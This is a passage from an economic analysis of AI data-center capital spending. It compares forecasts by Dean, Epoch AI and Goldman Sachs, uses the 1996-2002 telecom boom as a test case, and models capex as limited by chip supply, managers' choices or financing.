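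Other forecasters start with the supply of chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, multiplies expected growth in chip production, 1.65-fold a year, by a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in the chips. The world's AI computing would therefore grow about 2.25-fold a year through 2027. Dean derives spending from the number of chips: $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Revenue affects how Dean divides the chips between companies but does not limit the total. Meta's share shrinks, for example, because its AI revenue does not justify building as fast as its rivals.

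Dean's forecast for 2026 has not been too high despite leaving out a financing limit, and including one would have made it less accurate. The four hyperscalers alone are spending about $539 billion on AI in 2026, and Epoch AI expected worldwide AI spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year.

The omission matters more in later years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 successor to Dean's, projects that global AI data center capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Yearly growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because there are too few of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, the new capacity would cost about $10 trillion.

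Analysts' forecasts add up to $5.4 trillion of capex for the four hyperscalers and Oracle from 2026 to 2030. If AI keeps its 75% share of that spending and the five companies keep their 71% share of the world's AI computing, worldwide AI capex would be about $5.7 trillion. Europe 2031's forecast would require nearly twice that amount, and it does not identify where the money would come from.

Goldman Sachs starts from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future sales and adds the other spending the chips would require. It projects that yearly AI capex will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. Goldman Sachs does not forecast demand for AI itself, but the analysts who estimated Nvidia's sales must have guessed what its customers would want and could afford.

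| Forecast | How it sets spending | Does weak AI revenue reduce spending? | Financing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030 | Assumes enough | No | None |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Extrapolates | No | None |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Extrapolates | No, but compares the two | None |
| *GATE* | Optimizes | Only through lower expected benefits | The whole economy's output |
| Dean | Derives from chip supply | Only changes companies' shares | None |
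| Europe 2031 | Leaves implicit in chip supply | No | None |
| Goldman Sachs | Derives from Nvidia sales estimates | Only if analysts lower their estimates | None |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Extrapolates, then caps | Yes | A rough cap in the late 2020s |

An unstated assumption about future spending can affect results that seem to have little to do with money. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pace of AI research depends on the square root of the computing devoted to it. Total computing quadruples every year, so research capacity doubles. If computing grew only 1.9-fold a year, research capacity would grow 1.4-fold.

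The leading laboratories' computing can grow faster than the world's total for a while if they take a larger share of it. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing, expand a third faster than everyone else, and have about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry's capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. A forecast for one laboratory therefore has to estimate its share as well as the industry's spending.

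### Can financing replace revenue as the limit?

Even if a company can pay for data centers with advertising profits and borrowed money, a forecast of how much it can raise should still account for AI revenue. Investors lend to the company or buy its shares partly because they expect that revenue, and they offer less money when they expect less of it.

The strength of the objection depends on the source of the money. Without AI revenue, the four companies would keep about 80% of their operating cash flow and about two-thirds of their room to borrow under a limit of two times EBITDA. Lenders might lower that limit if AI revenue disappointed, but that would not reduce the cash flow. Funding from new shares is more vulnerable because the share price would fall at once. AI laboratories have the least protection because they have no older business to draw on.

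For several years, financing rather than AI revenue can therefore set the limit on what Microsoft or Alphabet could afford, but they would still need revenue as a reason to spend the money. Financing helps OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller cloud companies much less.

### The telecom boom of 1996 to 2002

The American telecom boom is a useful test of whether revenue or credit fails first. A 1996 law let new companies compete with the regional telephone monopolies, and investors expected enormous growth in internet traffic. Traffic was doubling about once a year, not every 100 days as many people claimed, and that was too slow to fill all the fiber-optic networks companies were building.

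Many of the new telecom companies had little revenue and paid for their networks with junk bonds, bank loans and loans from equipment makers. They earned too little to pay their debts, but lenders kept funding them until 2000, when technology shares collapsed and they found it very hard to sell junk bonds. ICG Communications filed for bankruptcy that November. Winstar followed in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more money to buy Lucent equipment. Global Crossing failed in January 2002 and WorldCom in July. WorldCom, which had also committed accounting fraud, had kept an investment-grade rating until May.

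Total revenue from American telecom services nevertheless kept growing through 2001. Lenders cut back before the industry's revenue fell, but only after the new companies' own revenue had fallen far short of what they owed. Anyone tracking total revenue would have noticed the bust more than a year late, and tracking only the supply of credit would have given little warning because credit was plentiful until lenders cut back.

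The established telephone companies are a better comparison for today's hyperscalers. SBC and Verizon had profitable local telephone businesses and could still borrow after the crash, yet they cut their combined capex by nearly 40%, from about $31 billion in 2000 to about $19 billion in 2002. Weaker demand, cheaper equipment and investor pressure to reduce debt all contributed, but lenders did not force them to stop building.

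The hyperscalers start from an even stronger position than SBC and Verizon did. Their debt equals about seven months of EBITDA, and their operating cash flow still covers nearly all their capex. AI laboratories and the smaller cloud companies are more like the telecom newcomers, because they depend on outside money and financial support from their suppliers. Demand for AI chips is stronger than demand for fiber was, since renters were bidding up the price of chips in 2026, while much of the new fiber sat unused in 2001. But idle fiber stayed useful for decades, whereas chips last about six years, so lenders would recover less from an AI company that failed several years after buying its chips.

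### A model with three limits

These arguments fit into one equation:

capex = the lowest of physical supply, what managers choose and what they can finance

Observed AI revenue affects managers' choices and financing. The runs below apply the equation to the four hyperscalers combined, starting with $718 billion of capex in 2026 and $172 billion of AI revenue. The assumptions are simple enough to change:

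- **Physical supply** allows capex to grow 50% in 2027 and 25% a year after that. The first figure lies between the 39% growth that analysts expect and the 65% growth in chip production that Dean expects. The second is Dean's estimate of how fast chip production can grow after 2027.
- **Managers** raise capex as fast as AI revenue grew the year before. If AI revenue did not grow, they cut capex by a quarter, close to the yearly pace at SBC and Verizon.
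- **Financing** equals operating cash flow minus dividends and interest, plus up to $500 billion of new debt a year. After a year without growth in AI revenue, lenders offer only half as much. Total debt has to stay below two times EBITDA.

Cash flow from the older businesses grows 10% a year. Each dollar of existing AI revenue yields 80 cents of cash, and each dollar of new AI revenue yields 50 cents.

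In the first run, AI revenue grows 56% a year, the recent rate at Azure, Google Cloud and AWS. The lowest limit in each year is in bold.

| Strong revenue, $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 268 | 419 | 653 |
| Physical supply | **1,077** | **1,346** | 1,683 |
| Managers' choice | 1,120 | 1,680 | 2,100 |
| Financing | 1,264 | 1,386 | **1,548** |
| Capex | 1,077 | 1,346 | 1,548 |

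Supply limits spending in 2027 and 2028, and credit limits it in 2029. The companies borrow $313 billion in 2027, $461 billion in 2028 and $500 billion in 2029, which is the most lenders will add in one year. Debt reaches only about 1.4 times EBITDA, so the companies are limited in 2029 by that annual cap rather than by their total debt. If lenders offered $450 billion a year instead of $500 billion, credit would become the limit in 2028.

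In the second run, AI revenue stays at its 2026 level.

| Disappointment in 2027, $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| Physical supply | **1,077** | 1,346 | 1,683 |
| Managers' choice | 1,120 | **808** | **606** |
| Financing | 1,216 | 1,010 | 1,076 |
| Capex | 1,077 | 808 | 606 |

Capex in 2027 is the same as in the first run, because managers have already placed their orders by the time they see the revenue. Capex falls in 2028, when managers choose to spend $202 billion less than they could finance. By 2029 they spend less than in 2026 and have cash left over to repay debt.

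The rule for managers is the least certain part of the model. If managers were as determined as Mark Zuckerberg has been with Reality Labs and tried to keep capex at $1,077 billion, credit would limit them to $1,010 billion in 2028 and $1,066 billion in 2029. Even if lenders refused any new debt in 2028, the companies could spend about $760 billion, more than in 2026. If today's AI revenue also disappeared that year, they could spend about $622 billion. The combined figures somewhat overstate what the companies could spend, because Amazon would run short of money well before Microsoft.

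Better chips would reduce the effect of the cuts. If a dollar spent on data centers bought 40% more computing each year, the companies would buy 5.9 times as much computing in 2029 as in 2026 in the first run and 2.3 times as much in the second. With determined managers, they would buy 4.1 times as much.

The model can also show which limit to expect at other growth rates. The next table assumes that AI revenue grows at the same rate in 2027 and 2028.

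| Yearly growth in AI revenue | What limits capex in 2028 | Capex in 2028, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 41% | Physical supply | 1,346 |
| 21% to 41% | Credit | 1,300 to 1,346 |
| 10% | Managers' choice | 1,185 |
| None | Managers' choice | 808 |

Between 21% and 41%, a forecaster who ignored credit would overestimate capex by less than 4%. Ignoring how revenue affects managers' decisions would be a much larger mistake, because capex in 2028 would be 40% lower with no growth in AI revenue than with strong growth. Credit matters more if managers refuse to cut capex, or if the forecast covers AI laboratories that cannot pay for their own data centers.

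Prices can help a forecaster tell which limit applies. When supply is short, chip rents and memory prices rise, as they did in 2026. When lenders pull back, credit spreads widen and developers with signed customers cancel projects. When managers lose confidence, they lower their plans even though chips are available and credit is cheap. If AI revenue rose while chip rents fell, the cause would be harder to identify, because either suppliers could have caught up or the companies could have built too much.
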